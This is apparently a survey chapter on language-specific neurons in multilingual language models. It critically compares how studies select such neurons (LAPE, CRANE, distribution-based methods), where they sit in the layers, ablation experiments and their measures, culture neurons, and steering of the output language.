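In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the role of script directly by converting sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese to Latin letters and running LAPE on both versions. They compared the two sets of selected neurons using Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

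If the neurons represented Hindi as a language, the selections should be much the same. In Llama-3.2-1B the similarity was typically below 0.3. Even removing the accents from the romanised text changed the selection greatly. The neurons for romanised text didn't match the English ones either. Larger models gave similar results although they could translate romanised text reasonably well, so the low overlap isn't simply due to a failure to understand the text.

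Verma and colleagues call the selections nearly disjoint, which is a bit strong for the higher similarity values. Two equal-sized sets with a similarity of 0.3 share 46% of their neurons, while two random selections of 1% would have a similarity of about 0.005. Some neurons therefore seem to respond to the language in both scripts.

They also shuffled the words in each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the words. This had much less effect on the selection. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and languages written in Cyrillic, the similarity was often above 0.7.

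The two experiments together suggest that LAPE neurons respond mainly to which tokens are present. They can't respond to script alone, because French, Indonesian and Vietnamese all use Latin letters and have separate neurons. Romanisation also replaces almost every token, so the experiment can't separate the effect of script from that of unfamiliar word fragments. Chinese and Japanese also fit the token explanation, since they share characters and therefore probably share many tokens.

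### Where the selected neurons are

The studies disagree about which layers contain most language-specific neurons. Tang and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues both report that these neurons are concentrated in the first and last layers. Gurgurov and colleagues found them mainly in layers 17 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, with only small peaks in earlier layers, and noted the contrast. The model, the set of languages or the selection rule could each explain the difference.

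Tang and colleagues and *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* both list the number of selected neurons in every layer, which makes a comparison possible. The table divides each model into four roughly equal groups of layers and gives each group's share of the total. (For LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, a neuron assigned to two languages counts twice.)

| Model | Selection | Languages | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
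|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | LAPE | 7 | 28% | 6% | 25% | 40% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | LAPE | 7 | 27% | 7% | 22% | 44% |
| BLOOM 7B | LAPE | 6 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 97% |
| SmolLM3-3B | LAPE | 7 | 14% | 2% | 20% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAPE | 7 | 5% | 4% | 24% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distributions, single-language | 7 | 5% | 2% | 12% | 80% |

The set of languages doesn't explain the disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B's language-specific neurons are mostly in late layers with these seven languages, and also with the 21 that Gurgurov and colleagues used. Sarasua and Saralegi used only four languages and found the peak around layer 29.

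The activity threshold is a more plausible explanation because it is the same for all layers, although some layers are much more active than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gates are open on 48% of tokens in the last layer but on only 16% to 21% in most of the middle layers, so fewer neurons there can pass the threshold. But the first three layers are fairly active, at 34% to 38%, yet LAPE selected only 56 neurons in them. The distribution-based method has no activity threshold, and an even larger share of its single-language neurons were in the last quarter of the layers.

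The remaining factor, the model, clearly makes a difference. With the same method and the same languages, LLaMA-2 has more than a quarter of its selected neurons in the first quarter of its layers, compared with a twentieth for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of LLaMA-2's early neurons are in a single layer, the first in the 7B model and the second in the 70B model. BLOOM has almost no selected neurons before layer 21, so Tang and colleagues' own results don't support a general rule about first and last layers.

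One possible reason is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1 about 128,000 and BLOOM about 250,000. A small vocabulary breaks many non-English words into short fragments, which the early layers may have to reassemble. This is speculation, and vocabulary size can't be the only cause, because SmolLM3 has about the same vocabulary size as Llama-3.1 but almost three times its share of early neurons. Training two models that differ only in their tokenizer would test this properly.

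The selection method also affects where language-specific neurons are found, at least for BLOOM. Kojima and colleagues found them in both the first and last layers of a 1.7-billion-parameter version, while LAPE found them only in the late layers of the 7B version. Kojima and colleagues selected neurons by average precision, which doesn't require a neuron to be active on most tokens, and they also counted attention outputs. Either could explain the early neurons.

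Information about the language is much more spread out than the selected neurons. A layer can represent the language through a combination of many neurons, none of which is selective enough for LAPE to pick out. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) trained a simple classifier to identify the language from a 560-million-parameter BLOOM model's vector for a single token. The classifier worked to some extent throughout the model, including in layers where one would expect LAPE to select few or no neurons.

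### How this changes during pre-training

Riemenschneider and Frank ran the same classifier on copies of BLOOM saved at different points in its training. After 1,000 steps, it worked well in every layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer. Across the later layers, accuracy rose until layer 5, declined until layer 14, and recovered from layer 15 onwards, eventually matching that of the earlier copy. The language had therefore become harder to identify from the early and middle layers. BLOOM might have had early language-specific neurons that it lost during training. Running LAPE on the saved copies would show whether it did.

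They also followed neurons for particular concepts, such as "earthquake" or "joy". For each of 200 concepts, they took up to 1,000 English sentences that contained it and 1,000 that didn't, and translated them all by machine. They then gave every neuron an average-precision score for how well its highest value in a sentence predicted whether the concept was present. They selected the 500 highest-scoring neurons for each concept in each language.

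Early in training, the 500 best neurons for a concept mostly differed between languages. By the end, an average pair of languages shared about a sixth of them, far more than expected by chance. The overlap grew most in layers 10 to 17 of 24, roughly where the language had become harder to identify. After 10,000 steps, activating the neurons for a concept in Spanish generally led the model to write about it in Spanish, but after 400,000 steps the model mostly wrote about it in English.

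The translated sentences may contain the same names and numbers in every language, which could make a neuron look like a shared concept neuron. Riemenschneider and Frank reasonably respond that neurons that rely on matching word fragments should be in the early layers, where overlap between languages was much lower.

They attribute the change to compression, meaning that a model with limited capacity saves space by storing a concept once instead of once per language. The results fit this explanation, but they don't show that limited capacity is the cause. The same trends appeared in the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, which has much more capacity. If limited capacity forces languages to share concepts, a larger model trained on the same text should share less or start sharing later. Measuring that would test the explanation more directly.

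### Neurons that change class from one example to the next

All of these selection methods give a neuron a permanent label. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, argue that a neuron's class depends on the input. They took questions and statements from three kinds of task, each translated into ten languages, and recorded which neurons were active on the last token, where the model begins its answer. For each example, a neuron falls into one of four classes:

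- all-shared, if it is active in all ten translations;
- partial-shared, if it is active in several but not all;
- specific, if it is active in exactly one;
- non-activated, if it is active in none.

In BLOOMZ-7B, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, almost no neuron stayed in the same class for every example in a task. Fewer than 10% of the non-activated neurons stayed inactive across all examples. Within a single input, fewer than 0.8% were inactive on every token.

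A neuron can change class constantly and still have a stable preference, so this finding is not necessarily a serious problem for LAPE, although Wang and colleagues present it as contradicting earlier work. Neuron A from the LAPE example has activation probabilities of 0.02 in English, 0.60 in French and 0.03 in Chinese. If we treat the three translations as independent, it has a 57% chance (0.60 × 0.98 × 0.97) of being active only in French and a 38% chance of being inactive in all three. The chance that it counts as "specific" on ten examples in a row is about 0.4%. Requiring the same class on every example will therefore rule out nearly all neurons, including those with a strong and consistent preference for one language.

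The same goes for inactivity. A neuron that activates on a random 5% of tokens has a 0.6% chance of staying inactive for 100 tokens. The result is therefore compatible with stable activation frequencies.

Averaging over a corpus hides how a neuron's activations are spread across documents. An activation probability of 0.60 in French could describe a neuron that responds to 60% of the tokens in every French document, or one that responds to every token in 60% of the documents and none in the rest, perhaps because it detects a topic or a style. LAPE gives both the same score. Collecting 100 million tokens makes the average very precise but doesn't help to tell the two apart.

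Topics can also differ between languages. Indonesian Wikipedia has more articles about Indonesia than French Wikipedia does, so a neuron for Indonesian place names could be mistaken for a neuron specific to the Indonesian language. Both Wang and colleagues and Verma and colleagues used translations of the same text, which largely avoids this problem.

Wang and colleagues also found that German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers. This seems to conflict with the large overlap between Swedish and Danish, but the two studies counted different neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues counted only neurons that passed a selectivity test. Wang and colleagues counted every neuron active in some languages but not all, including many that probably respond to the task or to the content of the question. Unrelated languages can share many such neurons.

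A better test of stability would score each neuron separately on news, fiction and legal texts in the same set of languages, then check how often it gets the same language label. If most neurons keep their label, the corpus average describes them well. If a neuron is specific to French only in legal texts, its label should include the type of text.

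## Switching language neurons off: what the damage shows

A neuron that responds mostly to French may still do nothing useful for French. To test this, researchers switch off all the neurons they selected for one language, measure how much worse the model becomes at every language, and repeat this for each set of neurons. The results form a grid, often called a damage matrix, with a row for each set of removed neurons and a column for each language tested. If the neurons are language-specific, the large drops in performance should all lie on the diagonal, where the removed set and the tested language match.

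### Comparing with random removal

Removing thousands of neurons might harm a model whatever those neurons do, so most of these experiments also remove an equal number of random ones. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, build this comparison into the measure. Write $L_B(S)$ for the average loss on language $B$ after removing a set of neurons $S$, $N_A$ for the neurons selected for language $A$, and $R$ for a random set of the same size:

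$$D_{A\to B}=L_B(N_A)-L_B(R)$$

A difference of 1 means that perplexity is 2.7 times as high as after random removal.

They tested three instruction-tuned models on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each neuron, they averaged the absolute value of the product over each kind of text and calculated each kind's share of the total. They then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest share for one kind of text. Loss on that kind of text rose more than it did after random removal, by an average of 1.82 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.19 in Llama-3.2-3B and 3.37 in Mistral-7B. On the other kinds, the average differences were −0.012, −0.060 and 0.006, respectively.

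The negative figures mean that removing random neurons did more harm than removing another language's neurons. A neuron that responds only to Chinese is close to zero on English text, so setting it to zero changes little, whereas a random set includes neurons the model uses for English. Subtracting the random result can therefore hide some damage to other languages. Random neurons from the same layers would have made a fairer comparison, because the Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the final layers, while the random sets came from the whole network.

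The largest effect was on Chinese in Mistral-7B, where switching off language neurons raised the loss by 8.58 more than switching off random ones. Guessing uniformly among the model's 32,768 tokens gives a loss of 10.4, so the damaged model probably did about as badly as that. A model that had only lost some information about Chinese should do better, since it could still favour common Chinese tokens. Perhaps the damaged model was assigning high probability to tokens from another language.

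### Removing LAPE neurons from LLaMA-2

Tang and colleagues set the neurons selected by LAPE to zero and measured perplexity on a million tokens of recent Wikipedia text per language. In all three sizes of LLaMA-2 and in BLOOM, perplexity rose mainly for the language whose neurons were zeroed. Zeroing random sets of neurons did not produce this pattern. The effect was less specific for Chinese and Japanese, where removing the neurons for either language also harmed the other. As the team removed more French neurons, performance in Spanish also got worse.

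They also removed individual weights, chosen by how much each one changed during fine-tuning on different languages, and found no clear pattern. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports more success with weights chosen by their accumulated gradients during fine-tuning. Removing the language-specific weights had more selective effects than removing a core set that was important for all three languages tested.

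Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, so Tang and colleagues also had LLaMA-2 70B answer general questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Neurons removed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 3.56 | 2.31 |
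| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 | 3.59 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 | 3.34 | 2.56 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 3.59 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 3.67 | 3.10 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 2.84 | 2.80 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 3.37 | 1.84 |

Each language scored lowest when its own neurons were removed, as the diagonal of the table shows. But removing one language's neurons also lowered other languages' scores, sometimes by more than its own. Removing French neurons cut the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29. Removing Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62 points and the Spanish score by only 1.50, and removing Japanese neurons lowered the Chinese score slightly more than the Japanese score.

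Starting scores explain some of this. Japanese started at 2.86 and couldn't fall below 1, so its loss of 1.02 was more than half of the largest possible drop. But Vietnamese started higher than Spanish, and removing the Vietnamese neurons still lowered the Spanish score slightly more than the Vietnamese one (1.02 points against 0.96). The table has no row for removing random neurons, so we can't tell how much of the damage to other languages would come from removing any set of this size.

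In one example, the model with its Chinese neurons switched off was asked in Simplified Chinese to describe the view from the top of Everest. It still answered, but in a mixture of Traditional characters and English, with Latin letters in the middle of the mountain's Chinese name. It could evidently still process the question but had trouble producing the right characters.

That fits Verma and colleagues' finding that LAPE neurons respond mainly to which tokens are present. Their removal tests also fit this finding. Setting neurons to zero did the most damage when LAPE had selected them on both normal and word-shuffled text, and the model then made spelling errors in Hindi. Removing neurons selected only on normal text, which should be the ones sensitive to word order, did less damage. In English and French, it even lowered perplexity, meaning the model predicted each language slightly better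 without the neurons selected for it.

### CRANE and the LangSpec-F1 score

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argue that selection should depend on what a neuron contributes to the output, since a neuron can prefer a language without being necessary for it. Their method, also called CRANE, works as follows:

1. Run the model on many samples of text in one language. For each sample, divide the output score among the neurons by passing it backwards through the layers while keeping the total constant. This is a form of attribution called layer-wise relevance propagation.
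2. For each neuron, collect these relevance values and calculate their kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the average.
3. Adjust the kurtosis for differences between layers, and select neurons that score high for the target language compared with the others.
4. Set the selected neurons to zero and test the model in every language.

For relevance values $R$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, kurtosis is

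$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Multiplying every relevance value by 1,000 leaves this number unchanged. The selection therefore ignores how much a neuron contributes, which is odd for a method based on contribution. A neuron that adds almost nothing to the output could still qualify if its small contributions come in rare bursts. Le and Li treat the selected neurons only as candidates and use the removal test to check whether they matter.

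The test used LLaMA-2 7B and a multiple-choice benchmark in each language: MMLU for English, C-Eval for Chinese, and the Vietnamese part of Belebele, a reading comprehension test. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Each random set is the same size as the set for the language in brackets.

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
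| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.475 |
| Random (English) | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.127 |
| Random (Chinese) | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.153 |
| Random (Vietnamese) | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.060 |

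Removing LAPE neurons did less harm than removing random ones in all nine comparisons. This is unsurprising for the other languages, for the same reason as in Armstrong and colleagues' results, but it is a failure of LAPE for the target language, because its Vietnamese neurons should matter more for Vietnamese than random neurons do.

The last column, LangSpec-F1, combines two quantities. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the drop on the target language, $\Delta_{\max}$ the largest drop on any other language, and $S_\ell$ the original score on the target language. Improvements count as a drop of zero. Then

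$$P=\frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell+\Delta_{\max}},\qquad R=\frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ measures how selective the damage is, and $R$ measures how severe it is. Switching off CRANE's set of Vietnamese neurons lowers Vietnamese accuracy from 0.3722 to 0.2233, a drop of 0.1489. The largest drop in any other language is in English, from 0.4579 to 0.3517, or 0.1062. So $P$ is 0.1489/(0.1489 + 0.1062) = 0.584, $R$ is 0.1489/0.3722 = 0.400, and the score is 0.475.

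This is the best result in the table, even though the same removal lowered English by more than ten points. Removing CRANE's Chinese set lowered Chinese by 1.6 points, English by 2.1 and Vietnamese by 3.8, so it harmed both other languages more than its target. The random set of the same size scored about twice as high on LangSpec-F1 (0.153 against 0.078).

The score also treats zero as the lowest possible accuracy. All three benchmarks offer four answers per question, so guessing scores about 25%, and the Vietnamese result of 22.3% was no better than guessing. A better measure is how much of its advantage over guessing the model lost. Removing the Vietnamese set eliminated all of this advantage in Vietnamese, but also about half of it in English and two thirds of it in Chinese. Removing CRANE's English set eliminated 53% of the advantage in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese,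 so by this measure the set isn't specific to English.

Le and Li describe the neurons as "language-selective but non-exclusive". That seems fair for the Vietnamese set, but the benchmark results give little evidence that the other two sets are selective.

### Predicting text and answering questions

Tang and colleagues found that removing LAPE neurons did serious, targeted damage, but Le and Li found that it did almost none. The results may differ because predicting text and choosing between given answers are different tests.

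*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* supports this with both kinds of test on the same neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The team replaced each neuron's gate value with its average over the other languages, rather than setting it to zero. Doing this to LAPE's Japanese neurons raised the loss on Japanese Wikipedia text by 2.17, which makes perplexity almost nine times as high. Yet the model lost only 6.2 points on the Japanese part of Belebele, compared with 23.6 points on maths problems where it had to write out its reasoning in Japanese. For Vietnamese, perplexity rose 2.5-fold and Belebele accuracy fell by 4.6 points.

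A multiple-choice test can miss a lot of damage because the model only has to rank the given answers. This happened when Gemma-3-12B skipped its weak neurons. Writing text is harder because the model has to produce every token itself, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

That doesn't settle the matter, because Le and Li graded written answers as well as multiple-choice tests. With the Chinese neurons identified by LAPE switched off, the 7B model's Chinese score rose from 2.4 to 2.7. These scores are low and noisy (the averages are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests 70 answers each), but the chat version's score started higher and barely changed, falling from 6.8 to 6.7. In Tang and colleagues' 70B model, the score fell from 4.30 to 2.46.

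So the two studies conflict on written answers. The reason could be model size, the number of neurons removed, or a difference in how the two teams applied LAPE. The neurons in the chat test also came from the base model, and further training may have changed what they do. Measuring perplexity after removing Le and Li's LAPE sets would take little compute and help narrow this down. If perplexity rose sharply for the target language, the difference in tests would probably explain the conflict; otherwise, the neurons probably differ in some way.

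CRANE's results also vary with the test. Switching off its Vietnamese neurons, which was so effective on Belebele, lowered the base model's score for written Vietnamese by only 0.2 points and its score for written English by 1.1. But in the chat model, the Vietnamese score fell from 7.0 to 4.9 and the English score hardly changed.

Removing neurons that mainly affect prediction in one language may still harm reasoning in another. Armstrong and colleagues gave their models 150 maths problems in English. Llama-3.2-3B solved 29.3% of them after losing random neurons and 19.3% after losing its Chinese neurons. The researchers suggest that the model learned some of its maths from Chinese text, but this is an assumption about the training data, with no direct evidence. With so few problems, the difference could also be partly luck. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing random neurons raised the score from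 30.7% to 36.0%.

### Zero or another language's value

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* shows how much it matters whether a neuron is removed by setting it to zero, the seemingly obvious method, or in another way. The table gives the rise in Llama-3.1-8B's loss on held-out Wikipedia text in the target language. "Distribution" refers to the paper's own single-language neurons.

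| Target | Neurons: LAPE | Neurons: distribution | Zero: LAPE | Zero: distribution | Other languages' average: LAPE | Other languages' average: distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.332 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 | 780 | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.141 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.075 | 1.843 |
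| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 0.406 | 0.881 | 0.918 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 0.239 | 0.419 | 0.336 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 1.724 | 0.834 | 2.169 | 1.596 |

Replacing neurons' activations with other languages' averages does 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron with the new method's neurons as with LAPE's. This is the team's headline result, averaged over the seven languages. The ratio is 5.4 on FLORES, a collection of translated sentences. Damage to the other languages stays close to zero. When the activations are replaced with zeros instead, the same calculation from the table gives a ratio of only about 2.4, and the average damage per language is slightly lower than LAPE's (0.37 against 0.41), although the new method uses fewer neurons.

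The gap between the two methods is largest for English. Setting its 188 neurons to zero barely changes perplexity, but setting them to their average activation on other languages more than quadruples it. Zeroing has little effect because most of these neurons are already close to zero on English.

The experiment shows that the model predicts English badly when neurons that normally respond to other languages become active. It doesn't prove that English depends on those neurons. In Li and Janson's terms, this is spoofing more than deletion. The result is still evidence of what the neurons do, and LAPE's 61 English neurons have no comparable effect.

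The team checked whether moving any neurons this far would cause the same damage. They picked the same number of random neurons from each layer and shifted each by as many standard deviations as the selected neuron it stood in for. This raised the loss by 0.013 on average, equally in all languages, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. So the damage depends on which neurons move. But the control can't rule out that the selected neurons all signal to later layers that the text is in another language, because the random neurons share no such signal.

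The gap between zeros and averages is harder to explain for French and Spanish. The team attributes it to neurons with negative values, which are common for English but rare for these two languages. The Spanish neurons average −0.01 on other languages, practically zero, yet replacing their values with other languages' averages does 11 times as much damage as replacing them with zeros. Individual neurons must therefore differ from that overall average. Perhaps a few have large values in other languages and cause most of the harm. Repeating the test without the neurons whose averages are furthest from zero would show whether this is right.

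Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared replacement values more systematically in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They studied units in the attention part of the network rather than feed-forward neurons, and replaced the values of a random half of these units. Mistral-7B normally predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% when each replaced unit was set to its most common value, 50% with its mean, 48% with zero, and 26% with its value on a string of random tokens.

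Replacing a unit's value with one it had taken on a random token did the most damage. A replacement can therefore be normal for the unit and still disrupt the model, because it doesn't fit the rest of the text. An average from other languages carries the same risk. Setting units to zero worked fairly well because most of the attention units had values centred on zero. Feed-forward neurons may behave differently.

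### Different numbers of neurons

LAPE selected 61 neurons for English and 1,057 for Indonesian in Llama-3.1-8B, so we can learn little about how specialised each language's neurons are by comparing the damage from switching them off. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) addresses this imbalance in a study of programming languages by taking the same number of neurons for each language, equal to the average number LAPE selected per language.

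Dividing the damage by the number of neurons is another option, but it favours small sets when the ranking puts the strongest neurons first. In Mistral-7B, removing the top 0.5% of neurons for Chinese raised the loss by 6.09, and removing four times as many raised it by 8.58. Damage per neuron was almost three times as high for the smaller set, although both sets came from the same ranking.

This doesn't account for the new method's advantage over LAPE. The two methods selected nearly the same number of Spanish neurons (616 and 619), but setting the new method's neurons to other languages' averages did about 25 times as much damage as doing the same to LAPE's. When the team matched the total number of neurons, the new method's ratio of on-target to off-target damage was 4 to 8 times LAPE's in Llama-3.1-8B and 20 to 32 times in SmolLM3-3B.

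Ratios of target to off-target damage are less precise than they look when the off-target damage is close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues report ratios of up to 595 to 1, but an off-target change of 0.006 is so small that slightly different text could double or halve the ratio. It is more informative to list the damage to the target language and to the other languages separately.

The Chinese results show that the grouping of neurons matters as well as their number. Replacing the values of the 27 neurons that the new method assigned to Chinese alone had no real effect, but replacing those of the 232 it assigned to Chinese and Japanese together raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Chinese therefore had no important neurons of its own, but it shared important ones with Japanese, which an analysis of only single-language neurons would miss.

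### When other neurons take over

A neuron may be important even if switching it off has little effect, because other neurons may do the same job. Pochinkov and colleagues note that redundancy is common in transformers, even those trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random units during training.

The distribution method's results hint at this. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the values of the 989 single-language neurons that LAPE had also selected with other languages' averages raised the on-target loss by 0.265, and doing the same to the other 1,983 raised it by 0.295. Replacing the whole set raised the loss by 1.20, compared with the 0.56 expected if the effects added up.

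One explanation is that each group partly makes up for the loss of the other. Another is that the effect has a tipping point, so the model may still recognise the language with half of the neurons changed but start predicting words from a different language once all of them are. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing one group and checking whether the other group's contribution to the output grows, as it should if the first explanation is right.

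Sarasua and Saralegi set to zero the language-specific neurons that LAPE identified in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the Basque, French or Spanish neurons mostly harmed that language, but removing the English ones did not harm English the most. After further training on Basque, removing the Basque neurons no longer harmed Basque the most either. Sarasua and Saralegi suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that when a model specialises in a language, its knowledge of that language spreads over so many neurons that no small set is essential.

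The English result may also have another explanation, which is that LAPE misses neurons that are quiet on English, and setting those to zero has little effect anyway. This is less convincing for Basque, which still had more LAPE neurons than any other language after the extra training. Applying the distribution method to the Basque model would help test this. If it found a small set of neurons with a large effect on Basque, the knowledge would be less spread out than Sarasua and Saralegi think.

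### Language and culture

Even if switching off a language's neurons harms only that language, this doesn't prove that the neurons process the language itself. German and Persian texts differ in the places, customs and opinions they mention, as well as in words and grammar. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate culture from language in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

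They assembled 85.2 million tokens of text about six cultures, each paired with one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The material included proverbs, poetry, social norms and survey statements such as "Family is important in my life" in German. They scored neurons on this text as LAPE does and selected the 1% with the lowest entropy as culture neurons. They also ran ordinary LAPE on Wikipedia and called a culture neuron "pure" if LAPE had not selected it for the matching language.

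On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure. Setting all of a culture's neurons to zero raised perplexity on that culture's texts more than removing the language neurons did, and the pure ones alone accounted for about 76% of the increase. Perplexity on other cultures' texts hardly changed, and zeroing random sets of neurons of similar size had a negligible effect.

These results show that the two selections differ and that both find neurons that matter. It's less clear that culture explains the difference. Each culture in the dataset has its own language, so a neuron that responds to any German text will look like a German culture neuron. Subtracting the LAPE neurons removes only the 1% that LAPE selects, so a neuron just outside that limit counts as pure culture even if it only detects German spelling.

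The type of text is another possible cause. Proverbs and survey answers are written differently from Wikipedia articles, so neurons selected on them should matter more for similar text, whatever its cultural content. Running LAPE on two culturally neutral collections, such as Wikipedia and software manuals, would show how much two selections differ because of text type alone. If about half of the neurons differed there too, the 56.7% figure would be weak evidence about culture.

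The 76% figure is also hard to interpret if the damage from removing different groups of neurons isn't additive. Removing only the remaining culture neurons might cause 24% of the increase, or much more or less.

Researchers could better separate language from culture by varying one while holding the other fixed. They could compare English texts about Iranian and Danish customs, then translate both sets into Persian and Danish. A culture neuron should activate for the same customs in all three languages, and removing it should worsen predictions about those customs in each. If a neuron is specific to a language, it should activate for that language whichever customs the text describes.

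## Amplifying or retraining language-specific neurons: output control and transfer

A language-specific neuron could pass any one of three tests and fail the others. Switching neurons off tests whether a model needs them. Amplifying them tests whether they are enough to change its behaviour, for example whether amplifying its German neurons makes it answer a French question in German. Retraining them tests whether they are a good place to add ability in a language the model handles badly.

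### Ways of raising a language's neurons

All the methods start by selecting neurons for each language and recording each neuron's typical value $m_i$ on text in the target language. While the model writes, a program then changes the selected neurons' values $a_i$ at every token:

- Replacement sets $a_i$ to $m_i$. Tang and colleagues use the neuron's mean value on the target language, and Kojima and colleagues use the median.
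- Addition sets $a_i$ to $a_i+m_i$. Gurgurov and colleagues introduced this version.
- A paired intervention does either of these to the target language's neurons and also multiplies the source language's neurons by zero.

Suppose a German neuron averages 0.6 on German text and takes the values 0.1 and 0.5 on two successive tokens. Replacement sets both to 0.6, while addition gives 0.7 and 1.1. Addition keeps the difference between the tokens, which is why Gurgurov and colleagues consider it less disruptive. But it raises a neuron already responding to German well above its usual level.

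All of these interventions deliberately "spoof" the model's internal state, as *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* says of its own paired version. An intervention's success therefore doesn't show that the unmodified model chooses its language this way.

### How often the language changes

LLaMA-2 70B sometimes answers a question in the wrong language, usually English. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of neurons specific to the question's language, the share of answers in that language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. With this change, the share was at least 90% for all six languages tested.

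Answer quality changed much less. GPT-4's average grade rose from 4.16 to 4.28 for Indonesian and fell from 3.70 to 3.57 for Vietnamese. Either GPT-4 hardly penalised answers in the wrong language, or the new answers were worse than the ones they replaced. Tang and colleagues also switched a model from Spanish to Chinese with a paired intervention, but they show only one example, which begins with the English word "Time".

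Kojima and colleagues set a harder task. They gave the model no prompt, generated 100 texts for each target language, and counted how many were in that language. The table shows the percentage of texts in the target language before and after they replaced the values of 2,000 neurons.

| Model | English | German | French | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 40 → 89 | 0 → 95 | 0 → 90 | 2 → 78 | 7 → 79 | 7 → 99 |
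| BLOOM 1.7B | 37 → 88 | 0 → 86 | 13 → 98 | 18 → 97 | 6 → 90 | 0 → 97 |
| Llama-2-7B | 83 → 89 | 0 → 23 | 2 → 7 | 1 → 35 | 0 → 50 | 1 → 10 |

The intervention worked less well on Llama-2, especially for French and Japanese. The model's mostly English training data may be one reason. The size of the intervention may be another, since 2,000 neurons are 0.9% of the units that Kojima and colleagues count in the small XGLM but only 0.15% of those in Llama-2-7B. The effect also depends on the prompt. When they asked Llama-2-7B to translate English sentences "into a target language" without naming one, the same method produced the intended language 58% of the time for both French and Japanese.

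The neurons that take unusually low values in a language were important. In BLOOM, setting only the low-valued Chinese neurons, which LAPE misses, raised the share of Chinese texts from 6% to 89%, while setting only the high-valued ones reduced it to 1%.

Changing the output language doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. In the same translation task, BLOOM switched to German 56% of the time, but its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, stayed at 1.3. It mostly wrote unrelated text or repeated the English. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch". Only the Llama-2 models produced real translations.

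Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages and tried to make it answer in each of the others. With the largest set of neurons, the paired intervention, which also suppresses the source language, succeeded 55.4% of the time with addition and 42.8% with replacement. Without that suppression, the success rates were 43.3% and 32.8%. They did not test the fluency of the forced answers.

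They also switched off the neurons for one major language after another while the model answered English questions. Without its English neurons, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. When its French neurons were switched off too, the answers that weren't in English were mainly in Russian. Some answers were still in English throughout, so switching off a language's selected neurons doesn't reliably stop the model from using that language.

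### Languages that resist

The broadest test is *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and the answers' relevance, as judged by another model. A method that did nothing would score about 6 out of 100, because one question in 32 is already in the target language.

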